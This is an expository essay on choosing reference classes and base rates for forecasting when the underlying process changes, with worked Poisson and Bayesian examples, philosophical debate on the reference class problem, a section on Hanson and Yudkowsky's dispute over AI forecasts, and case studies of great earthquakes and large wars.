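# Choosing reference classes when the underlying process is changing

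## What a base rate is and what change does to it

A base rate is the frequency of an event in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster counts as similar to the one at hand. The frequency can be per case, such as the share of new restaurants that close within a year, or per unit of time, such as the number of great earthquakes per decade. Forecasters like to start from a base rate because it reflects everything that shaped past outcomes, including influences nobody has identified. But it can mislead them because the process that produced those outcomes may have changed. Flood records from before a town paved over its fields are a poor guide to its floods now. The same problem arises in forecasting heatwaves, pandemics and the pace of technology, including AI.

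In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long a finished draft would take, and their answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and the team's own book took eight.

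The members based their own guesses on the plan, the chapters already written and the progress so far, an approach Kahneman calls the inside view. Fox's recollection supplied the outside view, a forecast from the statistics of a class of similar cases. Kahneman uses the base rate as an anchor and adjusts it for what is special about the case (Fox thought the team slightly below average). He calls the outside view's accuracy in this instance a fluke, but argues for it on more general grounds, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. People often disagree about which class to use, since any case belongs to many.

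The forecaster Ryan Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, points out that the term "base rate" covers two different things. One is the share of a population that has some trait. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random from it has a 5% chance of having red hair. The other is how often something has happened in the past. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of the last 50 years (Beck's figure is invented), 5% would be a sensible starting point for next year, but we couldn't call it the true probability, because political decisions drive the tests. The past frequency is useful only to the extent that next year resembles those years.

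### From a count to a probability

The usual way to convert a number of events per year into a probability is the Poisson process, a model in which events arrive at random at a constant average rate, written λ (lambda), and no event makes another more or less likely. If we divide a year into n short intervals, each with a chance λ/n of an event, the chance that none of them contains an event is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as the intervals shrink. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − e^(−λ) in a year and 1 − e^(−λt) over t years.

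Crovelli (2000) applied the model at the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Probability Models for Estimation of Number and Costs of Landslides*. The standard estimate of λ is the number of events divided by the number of years. Five landslides in a century give λ = 0.05, which implies a 91.8% chance of at least one landslide in the next 50 years. Crovelli concedes that real landslides may not be independent, but defends the model as a first approximation.

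If a record has ten events in 50 years and then four in the next five, the estimated chance of at least one event next year depends on the window, the stretch of past time whose data the forecaster uses.

| Window | Events | Rate per year | Chance of an event next year | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 years | 10 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.06 |
| All 55 years | 14 | 0.25 | 22% | 0.07 |
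| Last 5 years | 4 | 0.80 | 55% | 0.40 |

All three answers apply the same formula to the same record, and the highest is three times the lowest.

### Random error against bias

Five years of data are too few to settle on 55%, even if the last five years are the most relevant, as the final column of the table shows. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance alone produces in an estimate. For a Poisson process it is √(λ/T), where T is the length of the record, so it shrinks as the record grows. With five years of data, a range of one standard error either side of the estimate runs from 0.4 to 1.2 events a year, or a 33% to 70% chance of an event next year. For the first 50 years, the same range is only 13% to 23%.

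Old data thus reduce random error, but if the process has changed they also add bias, an error in one direction that more old data won't remove. Either error can be the larger. Suppose the rate did jump five years ago, from 0.2 to 0.5. An estimate from the last five years is then right on average, but its typical miss (the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error) is about 0.32. An estimate from all 55 years averages 0.23, less than half the true rate, but its typical miss is about 0.28, which is slightly better. In this setup, the five-year estimate is better only if the new rate is above roughly 0.56, nearly three times the old one, and that assumes the forecaster knows exactly when the jump took place.

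Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, bound the error of an average over recent periods by the sum of two terms: the largest gap between today's true mean and the true mean of any period in the window, and a statistical uncertainty that falls as observations accumulate. The best window is therefore long when the process is nearly steady and short when it fluctuates heavily. If the process held still for the last K periods and was very different before, a window of K periods is the natural choice. If the mean moves by up to Δ each period, with one observation per period, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the remaining error to Δ^(1/3). When the process moves eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, and the error doubles even with that window.

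A short window does not always give the better forecast, either. Beck considers how a forecaster early in the COVID-19 pandemic might have estimated the chance of annual inflation above 5%. It had occurred in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the last 30, so the base rate was either about 20% or zero. Zero is rarely a sensible forecast, and the usual fix is Laplace's rule, the opening example in Ryabko's *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020). After k events in n trials, the rule gives a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which raises the 30-year figure to 3%. Inflation then surged, so the longer record had produced the better forecast even though its older years were supposedly less relevant. Beck concludes that both base rates were weak evidence, because most of the years in either sample contained nothing like a global pandemic.

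### Four kinds of apparent change

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, and nonstationary if they do. Castle and Hendry (2019) suggest a practical sign of stationarity in *Modelling our Changing World*, which is that it does not much matter whether an observation dates from 1914 or 2008. They regard almost all social, political, economic and environmental systems as nonstationary. But a stationary process can still produce runs and gaps, and a sudden cluster of events has at least four possible explanations.

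The rate may have changed at or near a single date, which is called a break. Earthquakes triggered by human activity are a clear example, since they can begin and end with the activity. In a USGS dataset, *2016 hazard curve data for annual rate of exceedance*, the earthquake hazard near some areas with such quakes is more than three times the level in the agency's 2014 model, which excluded them. Where the quakes have stopped, the hazard returns to the 2014 level. When a break reverses like this, the older data become useful again.

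A drift is a gradual change over many periods. In Castle and Hendry's example, the average age at death in the western world has risen by about two days every week since around 1860. At that pace it gains nearly three years per decade, so an average over the last 50 years would be about seven years below the current figure. Every past year is a little out of date, and older years are more so, so no single date separates good data from bad.

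A cluster, meaning a period with more events than expected from the long-run rate, can also occur by chance, with no change in the rate. Five earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more struck between 2004 and 2011, and seismologists debated whether the world had entered a more dangerous period. *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011) tested the record since 1900 against a constant rate plus local aftershocks and could not reject that model. It recommended estimating the risk from the longest possible record, except where aftershocks were still under way. *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased* (Shearer and Stark, 2012) reached the same view after removing aftershocks from the data. It found that the rate of magnitude 8 earthquakes had been at a record high since about 2004 but had been almost as high before, and that the rate of smaller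 ones was close to its historical average. Shearer and Stark add that most random sequences have some feature that looks improbable in retrospect.

By contrast, Zaliapin and Kreemer (2017), in *Systematic fluctuations in the global seismic moment release*, studied seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size, and found that models with constant parameters did not fit the years 1918 to 2012 well. They interpret 1975 to 2004 as an unusually quiet period, followed by a more active regime. This does not flatly contradict the other two papers, which mostly look at the timing of events rather than their total size. Together, the findings show how hard it is to rule a change in or out when events are rare.

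Finally, observers may detect more events even though the events are no more frequent. *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?*, a USGS page, attributes the increasing number of earthquakes in the agency's main catalogue in recent years to the greater number of instruments. *Are Earthquakes Really on the Increase?*, an older USGS page, counts about 350 seismograph stations in 1931 and more than 8,000 when it was written. The added stations detected many small earthquakes that would previously have been missed. Loosening a definition also raises the count, so an agency that lowers its threshold for a "major" event will record a jump when the change takes effect.

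These explanations lead to different forecasts for the record of ten events and then four. If the recent run is a chance cluster, the whole record is the best guide and gives 22%. A break five years ago points towards 55%, though with the wide margin already noted. If the rate is drifting upward, even the five-year average is a little too low, because it describes the middle of those five years and not their end. If observers missed half of the early events, the true count was 20 in the first 50 years and 24 in all 55, for a rate of 0.44 and a chance of 35%. Better detection doesn't change the danger, but in this case it shows that the old base rate was too low.

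### What every forecast holds constant

Ryabko gives a short argument that no method can learn every pattern of change from the data. For any rule that forecasts a series of yes-or-no outcomes, there is a possible series in which the outcome to which the rule assigns the lower probability happens at every step. On that series, the rule never gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Without some assumption about the process, the best guarantee therefore comes from answering 50% every time and ignoring the data. *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* (2011) points out that a trend can also reverse as soon as a forecaster has fitted it, without contradicting any past observation.

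A process can change and still be predictable. Temperatures rise and fall with the seasons, and anyone can forecast that July will differ from January. R-bloggers' *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* says that forecasters normally assume the environment will keep changing in the way it has been changing. Any forecast has to assume that something stays fixed, and the forecaster has to choose what.

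The simplest assumption is that the rate itself stays constant, as in the Poisson model and Laplace's rule. If a quantity keeps growing, assuming a constant level is wrong, but assuming a constant growth rate may work. Castle and Hendry write in *Seeing into the Future* that such forecasts are excellent while growth rates stay at similar levels, but too inflexible otherwise.

A forecaster can also allow the rate to change but assume that its relation to a cause stays constant. The number of icy days varies from winter to winter, but the chance of an accident on an icy day may stay about the same. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space $\epsilon$-Machines* (2020) defines this property, conditional stationarity, precisely: the conditions may become more or less common over time, but whenever the same condition recurs, the outcomes have the same probabilities as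 before. This is a weaker assumption than a constant rate, but the forecaster must identify the right cause and predict it as well. The relation can also shift slowly, as when drivers switch to better tyres, and the forecaster then needs a separate window of past data to estimate it.

None of these assumptions covers what happens after the forecast. Castle and Hendry write that no known method can protect against a later shift, and that the practical task is to find relationships that survive long enough to be useful. The forecaster who answers 22% assumes that one rate has held for 55 years, the one who answers 55% assumes that a new rate has held for five, and both assume that their rate will hold for another year.

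## Choosing between rival reference classes

The choice between 55 years of data and the last five is an instance of what philosophers call the reference class problem. An event's frequency can differ across the classes a case belongs to, and we cannot tell from the frequencies alone which one to use. In *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagines a John Smith who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men of 30 live another year, against 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. He thought the choice among these classes had to rest on something other than logic.

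Choosing between two reference classes is easier when one contains the other, since the wider class usually resembles the case less, and harder when they only partly overlap. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, uses a standard puzzle from AI research in which Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Figures on Quaker Republicans would help, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate.

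Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects the definition of probability as a frequency and versions of all the other main interpretations. These include the subjectivist interpretation, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 22% a degree of belief still has to explain why they based it on 55 years rather than five.

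### Narrow classes and broad ones

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's influential answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Salmon (1971) points out in *Statistical Explanation* that narrowness and reliability conflict, because narrowing a class usually leaves fewer cases to count. Reichenbach knew this and held that practical considerations often decide which class to use.

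*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) recounts the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at New York's JFK airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on the total he had carried on that trip and seven earlier ones. The first estimate used the smallest possible reference class, the one trip on which he was caught, and multiplied 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. The judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between Shonubi's first and last known trips. Critics asked why the class was not all smugglers at JFK, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody proposed toll collectors as the reference class.

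By Salmon's test, a feature justifies a narrower reference class only if it is statistically relevant, meaning that the event's probability changes when we narrow the class to cases with that feature. Feature C is relevant to event B within class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). A man's age, job and health are relevant to whether he will be alive in ten years, but his eye colour and car number plate are not. A class is homogeneous if no feature, other than the outcome itself, divides it in a relevant way. Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class, which means narrowing by every relevant feature and no others, since an irrelevant split throws away data for no gain.

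The rule is clearer about which class we want than about how to find it. Salmon concedes that a case can belong to two equally broad homogeneous classes with different probabilities. More often, we suspect that some feature divides the class into parts with different probabilities, but we don't know which feature. Salmon calls such a class epistemically homogeneous, and most classes that forecasters use are probably like this.

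Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* also gives a proof in favour of narrow classes. Among forecasters who must give the same probability to cases they cannot tell apart, none can score better than one who uses the frequency in the most specific class available. This holds under proper scoring rules, which are rules that give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. However, the proof assumes that the forecaster knows the frequency in that class exactly.

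An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an event has a 40% chance in one half of a class and a 20% chance in the other, so 30% overall. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and lower is better. If the forecaster knows the exact frequencies, forecasting 30% for every case scores 0.21 on average, and separate forecasts for the two halves score 0.20. If the forecaster has to estimate the frequencies from past cases, random error worsens both scores, but it adds twice as much to the score of the separate forecasts. With ten past cases from each half, both methods score 0.22 on average, and with fewer the single forecast does better. So even a feature that doubles the chance of an event may not be worth using when there are few past cases.

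Later papers address such imprecise data. In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn argues that we should prefer the narrower class unless it is gerrymandered or we have no evidential basis for a precise frequency within it. The second exception must be common for rare events. In *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, Wallmann (2017) objects that one of Thorn's solutions leads to unreasonable probabilities when the narrow class has vague data and the broad one has precise data. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn (2019) considers overlapping classes without good data on the overlap, as in the Nixon case. There seems to be no agreed formula for either problem.

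### Treating the class as a statistical model

A more practical proposal comes from law, where each side has an interest in which class is chosen. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. She would like the court to estimate her background risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, because their risk is low. The defendant will point out that she smokes. Neither side will propose an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, so common sense is little help to a jury in choosing between the classes they do propose.

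Cheng argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too narrow resembles an overfitted model, which fits random noise and so predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad leaves out useful information. Statisticians have criteria that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, and Cheng would apply them to the classes that the parties to a case put forward. These criteria can identify the best of the proposed classes, but not the best possible class. That is enough for a court, where the opposing parties propose the classes, but a forecaster working alone has to propose them too.

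How well the criteria work also depends on where the candidates came from. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* argues that the criteria cannot correct systematic overfitting when someone designed a model with knowledge of the data, or when the list of models is too long because some are on it without a positive reason. Both situations can easily arise when the choice concerns dates.

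### A start date is a choice of class

"Since 1950" and "since the break" are reference classes, just as "men aged 30" is. In Salmon's terms, the date is irrelevant if the process is stationary and relevant if it has broken or drifted. Venn had earlier concluded from such a change that we can have too many statistics as well as too few. He put the average length of life in England at about forty years in his day and thought it had been decidedly lower a century before.

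A forecaster can apply Cheng's approach to the earlier record of ten events in 50 years and four in the next five. The Akaike information criterion, a standard way to compare models, scores each model on how well it fits the data and subtracts two points for each parameter. Using separate rates for the two periods improves the fit by 4.3 points but adds one parameter, so it scores 2.3 points better than a single rate. But this comparison is fair only if the forecaster already had a reason to divide the record at that date. If the recent run of events suggested the date, the margin overstates the case for separate rates, because the forecaster chose the class to fit the data.

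Dates differ from most other features because next year is not among the years anyone has counted. John Smith already belongs to every class that Venn considers for him, but next year belongs with the years since the break only if the new conditions last. Thorn's proof therefore does not directly support the shortest window, since nobody knows the frequency in a class that includes the future.

A date may also stand in for the feature that matters. In Beck's inflation example, using only the last 30 years lowered the forecast from about 20% to 3%, although a pandemic set the coming year apart. If a forecaster can say what changed, it is often better to select years by that condition directly. The class then regains older years in which the condition held and loses recent years in which it did not.

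### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AI

Choosing a reference class is harder when there are few past cases and none is very similar. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about what history implies for AI. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side answers a forecast by proposing a different class. One commenter had dismissed the Singularity (by which Yudkowsky usually means explosive growth in machine intelligence) by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world. The commenter put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%.

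Hanson chose a different class and reached a very different forecast. He sees a long history of steady growth, interrupted by perhaps four transitions to a faster rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. These transitions came with little warning, so another is not far-fetched. The commenter's class consists of things people believed, almost none of which proved true, whereas Hanson's consists of changes in growth that actually happened, so it contains only transitions.

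Yudkowsky does not accept that the earlier transitions show how the next one will go. In the discussion under *The Weak Inside View*, he says that he is predicting a qualitative speedup while Hanson is extending the same graph. Hanson's general reply, quoted in Yudkowsky's post on conversation-halters, is that people usually defend an inside view by saying the current case is exceptional, as they did about the dot-com economy. Hanson therefore recommends keeping an open but wary mind.

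Both have a point. If AI can speed up its own development in a way that farming and industry could not, that difference is relevant in Salmon's sense, and the old transitions may be a poor guide to the speed of a new one. But four cases are too few to test whether it is relevant, so the argument has to rest on causal reasoning, which makes it easiest to find a reason why this time is different. Another commenter under *The Weak Inside View* disputed even the count of four, saying that a closer look would turn up many more shifts, such as the evolution of multicellular life.

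Hanson has used more than one reference class. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he has also compared the current AI boom with earlier ones, seen no apparent difference, and put AI at least a century away. Past transitions suggest what could happen to growth if AI starts a new growth mode, while past booms suggest how likely a boom is to lead to such a transition.

### Several outside views

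Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, argues that every reference class depends on the forecaster's own model of the world, because judging which cases are similar requires a model. A demographer asked how long Kim Jong Un will live might start from North Korean men, whose life expectancy Manheim gives as 68, while a political scientist would look at dictators. Kim's relatives are another class, in which a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. A class defined in enough detail, such as dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Qaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, contains only Kim.

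Manheim advises consulting several reference classes. Some readers complained that this did not tell them how to choose, and one offered $100 for a solution. Another suggested weighting the classes. Manheim replied that weighting is better than nothing, but that understanding the cause first helps more.

Manheim uses the example of Tesla's share price, which had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year but stood at $1,800 when he wrote. The frequency of past prices was therefore almost useless for forecasting. If prices follow a random walk, in which each change is unrelated to the last, the useful history is the size of past changes, not past prices. Manheim recalls that in a forecasting tournament he took his probabilities from the prices of stock options and easily outscored forecasters who built their own models from historical data. This is one person's recollection,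 but it shows how a better model can change which quantity forecasters measure, as well as which cases they measure it in.

### The case against the term "outside view"

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes dropping the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but by his rough impression only about 20% of uses still involve one. People also use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a supposed bias by feel, or doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo thinks all of these can be useful, but he objects that calling them "outside view" gives them credibility that comes from research on reference classes.

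Loose analogies are sometimes called outside views. Kokotajlo credits Yudkowsky with the point that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does. By that standard, Hanson's four transitions look more like an analogy. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post agreed that calling Hanson's argument an outside view overstated its strength.

The same reviewer nevertheless kept using the term. The reviewer said that outside views are based on patterns and inside views on mechanisms, and that the distinction helps in following what an argument is meant to do, without implying that either kind is better or more scientific. Another reviewer thought the post too absolute, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and that is no reason to give those words up. This reviewer added that tabooing a word was meant as an exercise in recovering the idea behind it, not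 as a permanent ban. The reviewer remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" as bad for conversations and thought it would be better to ask people what they mean.

Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by his own, partly because he doubts that people share an understanding of the term "outside view". The two sides differ little in practice, since both want forecasters to be specific. Being specific is especially important when a process is changing, because a count of past events and an extended trend can then give very different forecasts, even though both are called "outside views".

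### A procedure for listing classes

None of these arguments yields a rule for finding the right class, but together they suggest a way to make the choice harder to bend:

1. Write down the candidate classes, including their start dates, before computing any rates.
2. For each class, state a causal reason why its cases should resemble the one being forecast. If there isn't one, leave the class out.
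3. Compute all the rates and report the full spread. Averaging the answers by formula can supply a single number, but it should not replace the spread.
4. Drop a class only for a reason that would have applied had its answer been welcome.

The first two steps guard against the two situations in which model selection fails. When the forecaster already knows roughly what each class will show, as anyone who has followed AI for years does, these steps work less well and the fourth step is the main protection.

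Suppose the record of ten events and then four is a count of floods in a town that paved over its fields five years ago, and that four similar towns paved theirs ten years ago and have had 12 floods between them since. Over those 40 town-years, the rate is 0.3 floods per town per year.

| Class | Causal reason | Chance of a flood next year |
|---|---|---|
| The town, all 55 years | The same rainfall and river | 22% |
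| The town since paving | Water now runs off faster | 55% |
| Four similar towns since paving | The same change, with a longer record | 26% |

The forecaster should report a spread of 22% to 55%. They could then drop the full record because most of it predates the paving. That reason would be just as good if the old rate had been alarmingly high. Suppose the town wants money for flood defences, and the forecaster remembers that the other four towns have sandier soil, which soaks up more rain. This may be a real difference, but they can drop the 26% from those towns only if they would have rejected a figure of 60% for the same reason.

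## Telling a change in rate from a chance cluster

The forecaster in the flooded town had reason to suspect a change in rate because they knew about the paving. Suppose they knew of no cause and had only the counts of ten events in 50 years and then four in the next five. They would first need to know how likely four events in five years would be if the rate had stayed constant.

### Testing the recent run

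At the old rate of 0.2 events a year, five years should bring one event on average. Under the Poisson model, the chance of four or more is 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or 1.9%. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the rate has not changed, which is different from the probability that the rate has not changed. It is well below the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use for statistical significance.

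The 1.9% figure overstates the evidence, partly because it treats 0.2 as the true old rate, when it is only an estimate from ten events. A fairer test fixes the total at 14 events. If one rate applied throughout, each event had a one-in-eleven chance of falling in the last five of the 55 years, and the chance of four or more falling there is 3.3%.

A bigger problem is that the forecaster might have found four events in any other five-year period just as striking. The record contains eleven separate five-year blocks. At the old rate, the chance that at least one of them has four or more events is 1 − 0.981^11, or about 19%. If the five years can start at any moment, the chance rises to about 40%.

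The right figure depends on how the forecaster chose these five years. It is 3.3% if they chose the period in advance, and nearer 40% if they chose it because they noticed the run of events. A forecaster who checks the latest five years every year, and mentions the result only when it looks odd, is also searching many windows.

### Comparing one rate with two

A p-value shows how badly a constant rate fits, but a changed rate may not fit much better. The Bayes factor compares the two. It is the probability of the record if the rate changed, divided by its probability if it did not. Neither hypothesis specifies the rates, so each probability is an average over the rates that seemed possible beforehand.

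A convenient way to describe those rates is the gamma distribution. Gamma(1, 5) has a mean of 1/5, or 0.2 events a year, and carries about as much information as one event seen in five years. With this prior, the probability of a stretch of T years with k events is proportional to 5 × k!/(5 + T)^(k+1). If the break date was fixed in advance at year 50, the two hypotheses give:

- One rate: M₁ = 5 × 14!/60^15
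- Two rates: M₂ = (5 × 10!/55^11) × (5 × 4!/10^5)

The Bayes factor, M₂/M₁, is about 1.7, meaning the data are only 1.7 times as likely if the rate changed as if it stayed constant. To get the probability of a change, the forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this factor. A 10% prior means odds of 1 to 9, which become about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of 16%.

After k events in T years, the expected rate is (1 + k)/(5 + T), which is 15/60 = 0.25 events a year if the rate stayed the same and 5/10 = 0.5 if it changed. Weighting the two hypotheses by their probabilities, 84% and 16%, gives about 0.29 events a year and a 24% chance of an event next year, compared with 22% from the full record alone.

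This is much weaker than the fit suggests. The best pair of rates makes the record almost nine times as probable as the best single rate does, but most pairs the prior allows fit much worse. The Bayes factor therefore depends on the prior. A Gamma(1, 1) prior, with a mean of one event a year, raises it to 3.5. A Gamma(1, 10) prior, with a mean of 0.1, lowers it to 0.6, which is slight evidence against a change. A forecaster should try several priors before relying on any one answer.

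### When nobody knows the date

If the date of the break is unknown, the forecaster computes a Bayes factor B(τ) for each possible date τ and averages them, weighting each by its prior probability π(τ):

B = Σ π(τ) × B(τ)

Suppose each of the ten early events fell in a different five-year block, and a break was equally likely at any of the ten boundaries between blocks. The Bayes factor is still 1.7 for a break at year 50, but it is 1.1 at year 45 and between 0.6 and 0.8 at every earlier boundary. The average is 0.8, so the data are slight evidence against a change. A 10% prior probability of a change falls to 8%, and the forecast rate falls to 0.26 a year. Choosing year 50 because it fits best, and treating it as known, would roughly double the Bayes factor.

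Outside knowledge can suggest that a change is more likely at some times than at others. *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) adds such knowledge to a standard algorithm for finding several breaks in a long series. The algorithm applies a penalty for every break it adds, and the new version applies a larger penalty to breaks far from the times the analyst suggests. Jacobs and Chen tested it on simulated week-long records of physical activity, each containing 13 moments of falling asleep or waking. When daytime and nighttime activity were fairly similar, the standard algorithm missed an average of 1.7 of the 13. The new version missed 0.5 with accurate suggestions and 1.2 with suggestions that were one to two hours off.

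The algorithm can find breaks away from the dates suggested to it. Jacobs and Chen also gave it four events, including Hurricane Katrina, that might have changed how much oil prices moved from day to day in the 2000s. The closest break it found was about six months from the nearest event.

### Watching for a change as data arrive

Those methods look back over a finished record. A forecaster who receives a new count every year needs a running test, and the classic one is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which dates from 1954. The forecaster keeps a score that starts at zero. Each year they add the number of events and subtract an allowance set between the old rate and the higher rate they are worried about. The score never goes below zero, and the test signals a possible increase in the rate when the score reaches a threshold.

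With an allowance of 0.5, a year with one event raises the score by 0.5 and a year with none lowers it by 0.5. The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and late ones. The delays below assume the score starts at zero.

| Threshold | Average wait for a false alarm at 0.2 a year | Average delay after a jump to 0.8 | Average delay after a jump to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 46 years | 4.4 years | 13 years |
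| 2.5 | 280 years | 7.6 years | 34 years |

Four events in five years, each in a different year, raise the score from zero to between 1.5 and 2, so the recent run would trigger an alarm at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. The lower threshold gives a false alarm every 46 years on average, so one alarm in a 55-year record is unremarkable. Raising the threshold avoids most false alarms, but the forecaster then takes more than three extra years to notice a quadrupled rate. A doubled rate could go unnoticed for decades at either threshold.

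Bayesian online detection replaces the alarm with a probability. The forecaster lists the possible run lengths (the number of years since the last change) and gives each a probability. Every year, each run either grows by one year or ends, with a chance of ending (the hazard) that the forecaster sets beforehand. The forecaster then raises the probability of the run lengths whose data predicted the new count well and lowers the others. The forecast is an average over all the run lengths, weighted by probability, so it moves gradually towards a new rate as evidence builds up. It still lags behind real changes, and a higher hazard shortens the lag but also makes the forecast react more quickly to chance clusters.

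### Counting records

Another test counts record highs and needs no rate. If a series is stationary and its values are independent, each of the first n years is equally likely to hold the highest value among them, so the chance that year n sets a record is 1/n. A century should therefore produce an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 records, or about 5.2, counting the first year. On average, only 0.7 of these should fall in the second half of the century. The chance of two or more records in the last ten years is only about 0.5%.

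The rule holds whatever the distribution of the values, so it is useful when extremes are so large that averages are unreliable. Its weakness is that it uses only the order of the values, so it treats a year that just misses the record like any other year without a record. It also fails when neighbouring values are calculated from overlapping data. For example, the rate of magnitude 8 earthquakes that reached a record high after 2004 was a five-year running average. Successive averages share four years of data, so one busy spell can set several records in a row.

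### The great earthquakes of 2004 to 2011

Only 11 earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more occurred between 1900 and 2004, according to *The Recent Rate of Great Earthquakes*, a conference abstract. The five of that size that prompted the debate represent roughly a sevenfold rise in the yearly rate. The simple test that gave a chance of 1.9% for the invented record gives about 0.1% for this rise.

The clustering of large earthquakes is much less surprising once the analysis allows for aftershocks and for having searched the record for clusters. In *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes*, the seismologist Andrew Michael compared the real record with simulated ones of the same length and average number of events. At least 30% of the simulations showed similar clustering, according to the blog post *clustering of large earthquakes* (2011).

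Shearer and Stark, in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, removed every earthquake that followed a larger one within three years and 1,000 kilometres. This excluded two of the five great earthquakes, both near Sumatra, where a magnitude 9.0 earthquake had struck in 2004. They then ran 100,000 simulations that scattered the remaining events at random over 111 years, and counted how often a pattern at least as extreme as the observed one appeared anywhere in the record.

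| Pattern in the real record | Chance at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of the 75 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more within 2,269 days | 85% |
| 3 of the 16 of magnitude 8.5 or more within 2,266 days | 97% |
| 3 of the 6 of magnitude 8.8 or more within 2,266 days | 14% |
| None of magnitude 8.5 or more for almost 40 years, from 1965 to 2004 | 1.3% |

The long gap before 2004 is more unusual than the cluster after it. But Shearer and Stark noticed the gap before they tested it, and they ran another simulation to see how much such hindsight matters. In each of 1,000 random catalogues, they tried many magnitude cutoffs and cluster sizes and kept the most surprising cluster. They found that 74% of the catalogues contained a cluster that should occur less than 5% of the time, and 30% contained one that should occur less than 1% of the time. They also object to hindsight in an earlier calculation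 by the seismologists Charles Bufe and David Perkins, who put the chance of a burst of great earthquakes between 1950 and 1965 at 0.2%. Bufe and Perkins appear to have chosen the magnitude cutoff that made the burst look most extreme.

*Random variability* and Shearer and Stark's paper do not quite settle whether the clustering is due to chance. *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes* (2013) reports a chance of about 1 in 300 that a random sequence would match the variability of the data, but concludes that this evidence is too weak to show that great earthquakes are linked in time. The magnitudes are also uncertain. Shearer and Stark calculate that overstating recent magnitudes by 0.1 would raise the apparent rate by about 35%.

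They therefore argue partly from physics. To explain the cluster, a mechanism would have to produce more of the largest earthquakes without producing more of the smaller ones. Aftershocks don't follow this pattern, and the researchers knew of no plausible mechanism that would. In Live Science's *Are We in an Age of Great Earthquakes?*, however, Bufe proposes that seismic waves circling the planet weaken faults already close to failure, and he gives a better than 50% chance of another magnitude 9 earthquake within a decade or so.

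No earthquake of that size struck in the ten years after Japan's in March 2011. This is only weak evidence against Bufe, because a constant rate based on the five since 1900 would give a 64% chance of a decade without one.

### Large wars since 1945

No war since 1945 has approached the death toll of the Second World War, and political scientists disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a lower risk of war. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset. It classes a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars in the 117 years to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five in the next 64 years, or one every 12.8.

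Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the year each war began and drawing its size at random from all the recorded sizes. In 62% of these histories, some period of at least 64 years had no more than five large wars. A burst like that of 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars, appeared in 11%. The long peace could therefore be luck, and Clauset estimates that it would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

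Searching the whole record for quiet periods only partly explains this result. Even if we treat 1940 as a date chosen in advance, the test that gave 3.3% for the invented record gives about 10% for the large wars.

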